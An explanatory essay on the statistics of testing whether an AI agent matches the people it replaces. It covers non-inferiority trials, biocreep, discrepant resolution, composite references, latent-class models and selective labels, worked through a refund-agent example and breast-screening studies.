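The MASAI trial in Sweden applied a non-inferiority margin to patient outcomes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two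 radiologists should read each examination and helped them look for signs of cancer, so the candidate was the combination of software and doctors.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to rule out a rate 1.2 times the control group's, which would be about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

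The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Screening with AI passed because the upper end of the interval was just below the pass mark of 1.20. The *p*-value for a difference was 0.41, which by itself would have shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

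The trial did not show that AI lowers the rate of interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. There was better evidence of improvement in a secondary outcome, the share of cancers found by screening, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading (*p* = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

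An agreement test would have counted every extra cancer found with AI as a mismatch. Measuring outcomes avoided this but required more than 100,000 women and a two-year wait after screening. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had to rely on the cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The researchers took this as evidence that detection had not declined. That was reasonable because the confidence interval for the ratio of the detection rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, which leaves little room for a decline.

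### Could the test have caught a bad agent?

Noise and mistakes make two systems look alike, so a careless test of superiority usually fails, while a careless non-inferiority test tends to pass. Medical statisticians call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its *assay sensitivity*. *Through the looking glass* points out that non-inferiority trials have no internal check on it.

One reason a trial can wrongly declare a treatment non-inferior is that patients switch treatments. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of this error can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. A shadow run can have a similar problem. Suppose the agent times out on 10% of claims and the software logs the staff's decision instead. An agent that is 1 point worse across all claims would then look only 0.9 points worse, and its chance of passing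 the test with 3,140 claims would roughly double, to about 5%.

A poor examiner does more damage. If the examiner decided each disagreement by coin toss, the agent would win about as many as it lost, and 80% of agents that disagree with the staff on 4% of claims would pass, regardless of how many of those disagreements were the agents' mistakes.

In medicine, the remedy is to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo in the trial, the trial could not have shown that a new drug was useless. The European Medicines Agency considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients go without a treatment that works.

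A retailer doesn't face this problem in a shadow run, where a bad agent's decisions affect no one. It can deliberately damage a copy of the agent and put it through the same test, without telling the examiner which decisions came from which version. If the copy reverses 4% of its decisions at random, its accuracy falls from 95.8% to about 92.1%, almost 3 points below the staff. On 3,140 claims, the interval for that gap would run from about −3.9 to −1.9 points, so the copy would clearly fail. If the damaged copy passes, the retailer shouldn't trust the result for the real agent.

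Random reversals are easy to spot, since many will be absurd. A more realistic control might be an agent that has lost access to the courier's records or that works from last year's returns policy. Such agents would make plausible mistakes, which an examiner in a hurry might overlook.

### Is the incumbent still as good as it was?

A non-inferiority test only measures the difference in performance between the agent and the staff. A manager who reads the result as "about 95% accurate" also assumes that the staff are still as accurate as when someone last checked. Drug regulators call this the *constancy assumption*. Since 1985, FDA regulations have included a warning that similar results from two drugs can mean either that both are effective or that neither is.

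Results can go out of date. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* mentions treatments whose measured advantage over a placebo has shrunk over the years. A margin based on the original advantage would be too wide.

Suppose the retailer runs its test in December, when temporary staff handle many of the claims and accuracy drops from 95% to 90%. The test would correctly measure the difference in December, and an agent with 90% accuracy would probably pass with a 1-point margin. But in January the agent would replace people who are right 95% of the time.

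The EMA expects drug companies to compare the old drug's results with those from its earlier trials, and to check whether the patients, the missing data and the departures from the protocol were similar. The retailer could likewise compare the mix of claims, the refusal rate and the staff's experience with those from the last audit. It would be better to measure the staff's current accuracy directly. The examiner could do this to within about 1.4 percentage points by deciding a random sample of 1,000 claims, including ones on which the agent and the staff agreed.

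Some incumbents have never been audited. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that comparing two treatments that both lack good evidence does little to advance knowledge, and usually recommends a superiority trial instead. A company with an unaudited incumbent would learn more by measuring both systems against a reference standard.

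### Small losses that add up

Agents rarely stay in place for long. Suppose that the retailer replaces its agent five times, and each version agrees with the one before it on 98% of claims. If the fifth version and the original disagree on a claim, the decision must have changed at one of the five steps, and each step changed at most 2% of decisions. The five steps together can therefore change 10%, which guarantees only 90% agreement with the original. (If each step reversed a random 2% of decisions, agreement would be about 91%, because a few claims would change back.)

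Margins on accuracy add up in the same way. With a 1-point margin for each replacement, accuracy could fall by up to 5 points over five replacements, even though each one passed its test. Drug researchers call this *biocreep*. The review of heart trials raises this concern about stents and valves, where manufacturers may test each generation only against the one before.

Larger tests don't prevent biocreep. With 3,140 claims and 4% disagreement, an agent that is half a percentage point less accurate than its predecessor passes 29% of the time. With 10,000 claims it passes about 70% of the time, because the larger sample is enough to show that the loss is within the margin. Five such losses would take the retailer from 95% accuracy to 92.5%, below the 93% it could get by approving every claim.

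Repeated attempts also raise the risk that a worse agent passes. A developer can produce new versions of an agent much faster than a drug company can produce new drugs. If a team tests 40 versions that are each 1 point worse, using fresh claims for each test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Feng and colleagues simulated this process for medical software whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates, some of them harmful. One simple policy compared each update with the version in use, and another compared it with the first approved version. Neither limited the errors that accumulate over many tests, and biocreep occurred regularly under policies of this kind. They then designed two policies that check updates against earlier approved versions and limit the total risk of error across the series of tests. These kept biocreep under control while approving nearly as many of the good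 updates as the simple policies did.

The usual remedy in medicine is a fixed anchor. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing margins at least partly on the old drug's original trials against a placebo, instead of relying on its result in a later comparison with another drug. For the retailer, a fixed anchor means every new version must be within 1 point of the *first* approved version, so the total permitted loss stays at 1 point however many replacements follow.

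A fixed anchor has two weaknesses, which may help explain why it was not enough in the simulations. Each new test is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck. And if the agent improves from 95% to 98%, a later version could fall back to 94.5% and still be within 1 point of the original. The retailer can guard against this by also requiring each version to be within 1 point of the best one so far.

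The policies in the simulations also assume that the cases don't change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees depend on this assumption and looks for approval rules that still work when the cases change. The retailer can partly deal with changing cases by keeping a copy of the first agent and running it beside the newest version on this month's claims, so that both face the same customers and forgeries. It can't do this with the original staff once they have moved to other jobs, so it will then need regular verdicts from the examiner.

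## Why does re-checking only the disagreements overstate accuracy?

The senior examiner needs to read only 400 files to find out whether the refund agent or the staff are more accurate. Using the same 400 verdicts to estimate how accurate each side is can overstate accuracy, because the retailer would count all 9,600 agreed decisions as correct, including any that both sides got wrong. For each side, it would add the disagreements that side won to the 9,600 and divide by 10,000. Medical laboratories call this procedure *discrepant resolution*, or discrepant analysis.

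| | Agent's accuracy | Staff's accuracy | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner reads all 10,000 claims | 95.8% | 95.0% | 0.8 points |
| Examiner reads only the 400 disagreements | 98.4% | 97.6% | 0.8 points |

Both accuracies in the second row are 2.6 points too high, because the agent and the staff made the same mistake on 260 claims and the procedure counts those claims as correct. The lead is still right, since the shared errors raise both accuracies equally. The retailer can therefore use discrepant resolution to learn which of the two made more correct decisions on these claims, and how many more, but not how accurate either one is. If the retailer required 97% accuracy, the agent would meet that requirement according to the second row but not the first.

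The distortion is much larger for rare cases. Suppose that 700 of the claims are invalid, spread as follows:

| | Claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 9,400 | 260 |
| Only the agent approves | 300 | 150 |
| Only the staff approve | 100 | 90 |
| Both refuse | 200 | 200 |

The agent refuses 290 of the 700 invalid claims, or 41%. If the examiner reads only the disagreements, the 260 invalid claims that both the agent and the staff approved are counted as valid. The count of invalid claims then falls to 440, and the agent seems to catch 66% of them. The staff's share rises from 50% to 80%, so the gap between the two is also overstated, at 14 points instead of 9.

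*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) mentions variants that re-test only one kind of disagreement. These can also distort the comparison between the agent and the staff. Suppose the examiner read only the 300 claims that the agent alone approved, and the retailer counted the other 100 disagreements as the agent's mistakes. The agent would score 97.5% and the staff 98.5%, even though the staff are less accurate.

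### The dispute in medical laboratories

Discrepant resolution was an attempt to be fair to new tests. A test that amplifies a microbe's DNA can find infections that a laboratory culture misses, but if the culture is the reference, each of those infections counts as a false alarm. Laboratories therefore ran a further test on these samples, reclassified the patient as infected if that test was also positive, and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

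In the 1990s, the statistician Alula Hadgu and others objected that re-checking only the disagreements is selective. The new test's own result helps determine which samples are re-checked, and re-checking can raise its score but never lower it. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would raise the score. If the examiner tossed a coin for each of the 400 disagreements, the agent would be judged right in about 200 of them, and its score would rise from 96% to 98%.

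Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that leaving the culture's errors uncorrected could be worse. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical example from 1990 in which errors in the reference make a test with 98% sensitivity appear to have 67.1%. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* found that discrepant analysis biased specificity only slightly, and generally less than relying on culture alone did. For sensitivity, which method was less biased depended on how often the culture gave false positives.

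Hawkins and colleagues conclude that either the re-checked figure or the plain agreement rate may be closer to the truth. Re-checking overstates the agent's overall accuracy by the number of shared errors, here 260 claims. The agreement rate is off by the difference between the shared errors and the 240 claims that only the agent got right, which is 20 claims. Re-checking therefore brings the figure closer only if the claims that only the agent gets right are more than twice as numerous as the shared errors. That is plausible for a DNA test that replaces a culture known to miss many infections. It isn't true of the refund agent, whose agreement rate of 96.0% was much closer to its real accuracy than the re-checked figure of 98.4%. A retailer that has examined only the disagreements knows about the 240 claims but not the 260, so it can't tell which figure is closer.

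The FDA held a panel meeting on discrepant resolution, the practice of re-testing only the disagreements, in 1998. It published draft guidance in 2003 and final guidance in 2007. The final guidance calls the practice "just a more complicated wrong solution" and tells manufacturers not to use it to revise their results. In its example of 220 patients, re-testing the nine disagreements raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the new test was right for only 96.4% of patients.

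The FDA also says that re-testing disagreements against a reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not how much more. The lead of 0.8 points is exact for the 10,000 claims tested because it is a count, but it doesn't give the gap in sensitivity or specificity, and it may not hold for a different mix of claims.

### Resolved and unresolved figures in published evaluations

Laboratories still use the procedure. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, it raised a new test's estimated specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements between two tests. For chlamydia in urine, sequencing agreed with the new test on only 3 of 11 disputed samples, but the reported sensitivity was still 100%. An infection that both tests missed could not have lowered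 that figure, because the sample would not have been sequenced.

*Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement both before and after disagreements were re-checked. The new panel, which looks for 16 pathogens in spinal fluid, matched 222 of the 260 positive results from the comparison methods, a positive agreement of 85.4%. The researchers then investigated the 62 disagreements and settled 28 in the new panel's favour, which raised positive agreement to 95.3%. Many of the positives that only the comparison methods had reported now looked like false positives. Some of the 222 shared positives may have been false too, but the researchers did not re-test them.

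*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) reports the panel's accuracy against culture without adjusting it after re-checking. On 1,544 samples of joint fluid, the panel had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 99.6%. Further tests supported the panel on 76 of its 79 apparent false positives, so recalculating would have made it look better, but the researchers reported those results separately. This seems the better practice, because 90.5% has a clear meaning (how often the panel finds what culture finds), and readers can still see that culture misses infections.

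Another approach is to treat the result shared by two of three tests as the "consensus". Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, used this rule to compare two respiratory tests on 2,000 swabs, with a third test settling 64 disagreements about influenza A and B, RSV and the COVID-19 virus. But when the first two tests agree, they already form a majority, so the third can't correct an error they share, and the rule amounts to discrepant resolution. For these four viruses, the new test's positive agreement was 92.0% with the older test and 97.7% with the consensus.

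The vote can also get the disagreements wrong. It overruled the new test on 14 samples that the new test had called positive for influenza A. When Pryce and colleagues sequenced the genetic material that the test had copied, all 14 sequences matched influenza A. They couldn't entirely exclude contamination, but they think the swabs probably held very little virus, which had decayed during months of storage before the third test. The refund examiner would be in a similar position if the courier had deleted its tracking records before the examiner opened the file. (A later section looks at the second reviewers in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.)

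A third test that works in the same way as the new one has the opposite fault, since it may repeat the new test's mistakes. Freeman, Tsertsvadze and colleagues (2017), in *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*, reviewed ten studies of panels for gut infections. Four of the studies re-checked disagreements, but with methods that were not independent enough of the tests under comparison. Freeman and colleagues therefore reported agreement in both directions. The panels found 93% of the infections that standard methods found, while standard methods found only 68% of those that the panels found. Whether the extra infections mattered to patients remained unclear. (The next section discusses who should settle the retailer's disagreements.)

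### Checking a sample of the agreements

The most direct fix is for the examiner to also read some of the claims on which the two systems agree. Meier suggested this for laboratory tests in 1998, and Hawkins and colleagues supplied the formulas a year later. The retailer would send the examiner all 400 disagreements and a random 500 of the 9,600 agreements. On average, those 500 would include 13 or 14 of the 260 shared errors (500 × 260 / 9,600 ≈ 13.5).

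Suppose the examiner finds 14. The retailer can't just pool the 900 files, because the agent is right on only 726 of them, or 80.7%. Disagreements make up 44% of those files but only 4% of all claims. Each sampled agreement has to stand for 19.2 claims, so 14 errors become about 269. The agent's estimated accuracy is then

(9,600 − 269 + 240) / 10,000 = 95.7%.

The 95% interval for the error rate among agreements is 1.7% to 4.6%, which puts the agent's accuracy between 93.9% and 96.8% and rules out 98.4%. The staff's estimated accuracy is 94.9%, with an interval of 93.1% to 96.0%. The overlap between the two accuracy intervals doesn't cast doubt on the agent's lead, because shared errors lower both accuracies equally.

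The same sample also corrects the estimated share of invalid claims that the agent caught. If all 14 errors were invalid claims that both sides approved, there were about 709 invalid claims in total, and the agent caught 41% of them, with an interval from about 33% to 48%.

A simple random sample of 900 claims would measure the agent's accuracy about as precisely, but it would contain only about 36 disagreements, and the margin of error on the agent's lead would be 1.3 points instead of 0.4.

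For some measures, the sampling design also greatly reduces the number of checks needed. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example with 3,000 specimens, in which a perfect test checks 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. The new test's sensitivity is 90% when judged by the older test's results, 95.6% when estimated from the weighted sample, and 98.6% when only the disagreements are re-checked. They calculate that without this design, the same precision would have taken about 1,450 checks with the perfect test instead of 800.

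The method assumes that the sample is random and the examiner is right. The retailer should also mix the files and hide both decisions from the examiner, who may be less willing to overrule the agent and the staff after seeing that they agreed.

### Composite reference standards

When no single examiner or record can settle a case, a *composite reference standard* can settle it by combining several sources under a fixed rule. One of the FDA's examples is diagnosing *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, from a combination of culture, tissue examination and a chemical test. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* reviews tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, which have no gold standard, and compares them with the patient's infection status. It warns that discrepant analysis may have inflated the estimates in recent studies.

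For refunds, the three sources might be the courier's record, the payment record and the warehouse's inspection of the returned item. The retailer then has to decide how many of these checks a claim must fail to count as invalid. Suppose each check correctly fails 80% of invalid claims and wrongly fails 1% of valid ones, and the checks err independently. If one failed check is enough, the rule misses only about 6 of the 700 invalid claims but wrongly counts about 276 valid ones as invalid. If two failed checks are required, it wrongly counts only about 3 valid claims as invalid but misses about 73 invalid ones. The composite makes mistakes under either rule, and it will miss more invalid claims under both if the same forgeries tend to get past all three checks.

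The FDA recommends creating the rule independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any samples. It also rejects any rule that uses those results, including to decide which cases get extra checks. A vote that includes the agent would therefore not qualify. The retailer would have to apply the same checks to every claim, or to a random sample, whether or not the agent and the staff agreed.

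### Latent-class estimation

Statisticians have also tried to estimate accuracy without a reference standard. Latent-class methods treat the right answer as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of results. In 1980, Hui and Walter published a method that does this with two tests and two populations.

Suppose that half of the 10,000 claims come from new customers and half from returning ones, and that invalid claims are more common among the new customers. There are six unknowns:

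- the share of invalid claims in each group (two unknowns)
- the share of invalid claims that the agent refuses, and the share that the staff refuse (two unknowns)
- the share of valid claims that the agent refuses, and the share that the staff refuse (two unknowns)

The log records four counts for each group: both refuse, only the agent refuses, only the staff refuse, and both approve. These must add up to 5,000, so each group gives three independent equations and the two groups together give six. One group alone would give three equations for five unknowns.

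The equations require an assumption called *conditional independence*. It means that among invalid claims, the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's, and likewise among valid claims. If *v* is the share of invalid claims in a group, the share that both refuse is then

*v* × *s*A × *s*S + (1 − *v*) × *f*A × *f*S,

where *s*A and *s*S are the shares of invalid claims that the agent and the staff refuse, and *f*A and *f*S are the shares of valid claims that they refuse. Multiplying these shares is correct only if the mistakes are independent. If a good forgery tends to fool both the agent and the staff, the formula needs a correction for invalid claims and another for valid ones, which makes eight unknowns for six equations. A third group of customers would add three equations but wouldn't solve the problem, because its counts would be another mixture of the same two patterns. The method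 also assumes that the agent and the staff perform equally well in every group.

The refund agent and the staff do share errors. They both approve 260 of the 700 invalid claims, but would both approve only about 205 if their mistakes were independent. Suppose 500 of the invalid claims come from new customers and 200 from returning ones, with the same pattern of mistakes in each group. Solving the six equations gives about 502 invalid claims instead of 700, and an accuracy of 97.8% for the agent instead of 95.8%. This is only slightly closer to the true figure than the 98.4% from discrepant resolution. More data would not fix the error, and the retailer would get no warning of it because the solution fits the counts exactly.

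With three tests, one population is enough, because the eight possible combinations of results give seven equations for seven unknowns, but the tests must still be independent. *Comparing urine samples and cervical swabs for Chlamydia testing* collected three specimens from each of 603 women and applied a latent-class analysis to all the test results, so its estimates did not depend on how the researchers classified the disagreements.

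Hawkins and colleagues considered independence "highly questionable" in most cases, and they cite later models that allow for related errors. AI systems' errors are often related, as a later section explains. But those models also require assumptions about how the errors are related. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates, so it recommends reporting the range of results from several models.

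## How can one tell that the new agent is right and the incumbent wrong?

The senior examiner in the refund example settled all 400 disagreements, 240 for the agent and 160 for the staff. Real disagreements are usually harder to settle reliably. A file may lack the document that would decide it, a claim may reasonably go either way, or the examiner may have learned the job from the people whose decisions are under review.

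### Five kinds of disagreement

| What the examiner finds | Example | Effect on the acceptance decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | Staff overlooked a delivery record | Counts for the agent |
| Staff right | The agent accepted a forged receipt | Counts against the agent |
| Both acceptable | The policy allows a refund or a replacement | Counts for neither |
| Both wrong | Staff pay $40, the agent pays $60, and the policy says $50 | Counts for neither, but lowers both accuracies |
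| Undecided | The courier has deleted its records | Widens the range of possible results |

If the only options are "approve" and "refuse" and exactly one is correct, then when the new agent and the incumbent disagree, one of them is right and the other is wrong. If there are more options, or the policy leaves room for judgment, both decisions could be acceptable or both could be wrong.

An agreement rate counts all five kinds of disagreement as the agent's errors. When both decisions are acceptable, the agent shouldn't be marked down, but the retailer should still check whether it consistently favors one option. An agent that pays a refund wherever staff would have sent a replacement may cost more without making a mistake. Claims that both the agent and the staff got wrong matter mainly if the retailer requires a minimum accuracy, though a cluster of them may mean that the returns policy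 is unclear.

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) sorted real disagreements in a similar way. They compared an AI's recommendations with doctors' decisions at 461 online urgent-care visits. The two differed on the diagnosis, drugs, tests or referrals at 199 visits, so the agreement rate was 57%. Experienced physicians then rated both sides' decisions on a scale from "optimal" to "potentially harmful". In 111 of the 199 disagreements, the ratings differed and at least one side's decision was inadequate or worse. The AI was rated higher in 71 of these and the doctor in 40. In the other 88, either both decisions were at least reasonable or both got the same poor rating. The physicians also rated a random sample of the agreements, so the researchers could estimate that both decisions were worse than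 reasonable at about 5% of all visits.

### Who should decide?

| Arbiter | Independence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded panel of outside experts | High | High | Experts disagree with each other |
| Experts who share the incumbent's habits | Low | High | They repeat the incumbent's mistakes |
| A third AI model | Uncertain | Low | It may repeat the candidate's mistakes |
| A check that software can run, such as a test, a calculation or a proof | High | Low once someone has written it | It may check the wrong thing |
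| Consistency check | High | Low | It finds some errors but can't confirm a right answer |
| Later outcome | High | Low, but slow | It may be missing, or due to chance |

Expert panels take a lot of time. Zeltzer and colleagues' reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each case. At that rate, having two reviewers check each of the retailer's 400 files would take about 270 hours in total. Experts also disagree with each other most often on the cases where the retailer most needs their judgment, those where the new agent and the incumbent differ. In the study, two reviewers rated each case, and a third joined if their ratings were far apart. This happened in 114 of the 199 disagreements but in only 2 of the 85 agreements the reviewers checked.

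These reviewers also knew which recommendation came from the AI, because its structured output looked nothing like a doctor's notes. Employees of K Health, which makes the AI and paid for the study, took part in the adjudication. Both are weaknesses in a study that favours the AI. The retailer could hide which system made each decision by rewriting both decisions in the same format and showing them in random order. It could also have the examiner decide each claim before seeing either answer.

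Reviewers can be blinded even when the answer key comes from the incumbent's own work. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested an AI system that extracts data from medical studies. Blinded reviewers corrected the data that the original authors had extracted. Measured against this corrected key, the AI was 93.1% accurate and graduate-level researchers were 79.7%.

The largest test of arbiters who share the incumbent's habits comes from British breast screening, where two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI on old mammograms from 45,602 women. Working in pairs, 22 mammogram readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer in the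 39 months after screening.

For 371 of these women, the cancer was found only after the original screening. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124 of them, while the two human readers had flagged 51. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 31 and 21, removing most of the AI's advantage. In total, the arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer.

The arbiters knew which opinion was the AI's, but they weren't simply being stubborn when they overruled it. They were right in 96% of those decisions, which included dismissing 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Among the cancers that the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed, 84 had a recorded location, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place.

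A runnable check has no such habits, but its author may have made mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks in which software tests decide whether an AI's solution works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, for example because the tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports on an audit of part of an older set, in which at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audited tasks were chosen because models often failed them, and they made up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all its tasks have this fault.

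The SWE-Bench Pro audit also shows how a third model performs as an arbiter. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The engineers named overly weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-led review. Weak tests make a model look better than it is, so the ones the AI-led review missed would have favoured a candidate. A third model seems more useful for choosing which files a person should read than for deciding which system is right.

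When nobody knows the right answer, one can still look for answers that contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to his record. The retailer could add evidence of forgery to a claim and see whether the agent switches from "refuse" to "approve". An agent that does so must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Passing the test proves little, though, because a program that approves every claim would pass too.

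### Evidence that incumbents were wrong

Later outcomes give the clearest evidence that a candidate detected something the incumbent missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women. The system flagged 25.0% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, and 25.1% of those found at the next screening three years later. In a simulation with the AI as second reader, before any arbitration, the human and the AI together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found.

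The AI can flag the right woman without locating her cancer. It marked the exact spot in only 58.1% of the flagged cancers diagnosed between screenings and 53.1% of those found at the next one. By that stricter standard, it caught about one in seven. A high risk score can also be weak evidence that the AI detected a cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, 38% of the cancers that appeared between screenings were in the top tenth of AI risk scores, but that tenth contains more than 100,000 examinations.

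A later cancer also does not prove that the readers made a mistake, since it may not have been visible yet. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 such cancers. They classed 17% as clear misses and 41% as true negatives, and the rest showed only minimal signs. The AI had marked the right place in 35% of the cases and a wrong place in 24%.

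Results also vary with the patients. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covered 454 women with cancer in the second breast. On mammograms, an AI found 66 cancers that radiologists missed, and radiologists found 38 that the AI missed. Both missed 145, which were found by other methods. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covered women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, the AI located only 3 of the 18 cancers that readers had missed.

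All these studies used old images. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested an AI during live screening of 10,889 women in Scotland. They hid its opinion until the ordinary reading was over, then sent the 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had flagged to human reviewers. The reviewers called back 55 women, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cases that ordinary reading had found. So the disagreements revealed real errors by the incumbent, but at a rate of only about one in 120. (The MASAI trial avoided the question of who was right in each case by comparing randomised groups.)

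Models have also exposed mistakes in answers that people wrote. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, 350 according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) recorded 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the set. Some corrections may have been to the wording instead of the answer. Even so, a model could have lost marks for solving those problems correctly.

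Ordinary human labelling has similar faults. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases in which models had disagreed with human labels. The humans were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 "errors" and in 13 of GPT-4o's 31, though most of the others were real model errors. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, and an expert later reviewed a set of cases focused on disagreements with models. The labels people had applied were nearly always right, but for many categories people had missed about half of the texts that should have had the label. The share missed is probably lower in the full dataset, because omissions would tend to show up as disagreements and so be overrepresented in the reviewed set.

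In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models and people marked passages with particular faults, such as propaganda. Reviewers then checked a sample without knowing who had made each mark, and could call a mark "undecidable". The model marks they judged correct overlapped with human marks by only 24%, or 51% on a looser measure.

### When the incumbent knew more

In the Scottish study, human reviewers dismissed the AI's extra flags on 1,290 of 1,345 mammograms, often because they had information that the AI lacked. In 53.6% of these, earlier images showed that the suspicious area hadn't changed. In others, the AI had marked a surgical scar or an area that doctors had already investigated.

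Doctors had a similar advantage in Zeltzer and colleagues' study. The AI relied on a written questionnaire and the patient's health record, but some patients told the doctor something different on the video call. One mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only during the call. Doctors could also see problems such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

Suppose a customer phones the retailer and admits that she broke the item herself. The staff member refuses the refund but doesn't write down why. The agent approves the refund, and an examiner who reads only the file will side with the agent. The examiner therefore needs all the information that either the staff member or the agent had. Before ruling against the staff member, the examiner should also ask for the reason for the refusal, without revealing the agent's decision. If the agent won't have access to phone calls once it is deployed either,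 its approval still counts as a mistake. The remedy is to give it notes of the calls, which may be easier than improving its judgment.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Later outcomes are harder to use because some are never observed. If a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the *selective labels problem* in 2017. A shadow run has the same gap, because only the incumbent's decisions have outcomes to observe.

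Suppose the retailer's customers send goods back only after staff approve a claim, and the warehouse can then tell whether the claim was valid. The warehouse can identify claims the staff wrongly approved, but not claims they wrongly refused. Of the 100 claims that only the staff approved, it would find that the agent was right to refuse 90. No goods come back for the 300 that only the agent approved, so the warehouse can't check those. The observed score is therefore 90 to 10 in the agent's favour, although the full score across all 400 claims is 240 to 160.

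Breast screening has a bias in the other direction. In Warren and colleagues' study, the two original readers had flagged 100% of the cancers found at screening, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if one of them had flagged it.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with missing outcomes in bail decisions. They used the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance, and that some judges are more lenient than others. The idea is easier to follow with loans:

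1. A bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer grants 900 loans, of which 90 default. The strict one grants 800, of which 64 default.
2. A model ranks the lenient officer's 900 loans by risk and refuses the riskiest 100. The bank knows how all 900 turned out, so it can see that these 100 include 40 defaults.
3. The remaining 800 loans contain 50 defaults. The model has therefore done better than the strict officer, who granted the same number of loans to similar applicants and had 64 defaults.

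This comparison can't test a model more generous than the most lenient officer. The refund agent approves 97% of claims, so the retailer could use the comparison only if some staff member approves at least that share.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in the missing outcomes for cases on which experts are consistent. If several experts would all refuse a case, the method assumes that refusal was right. This is reasonable for obvious forgeries, but it would hide a mistake that all the staff make, such as following an outdated returns policy.

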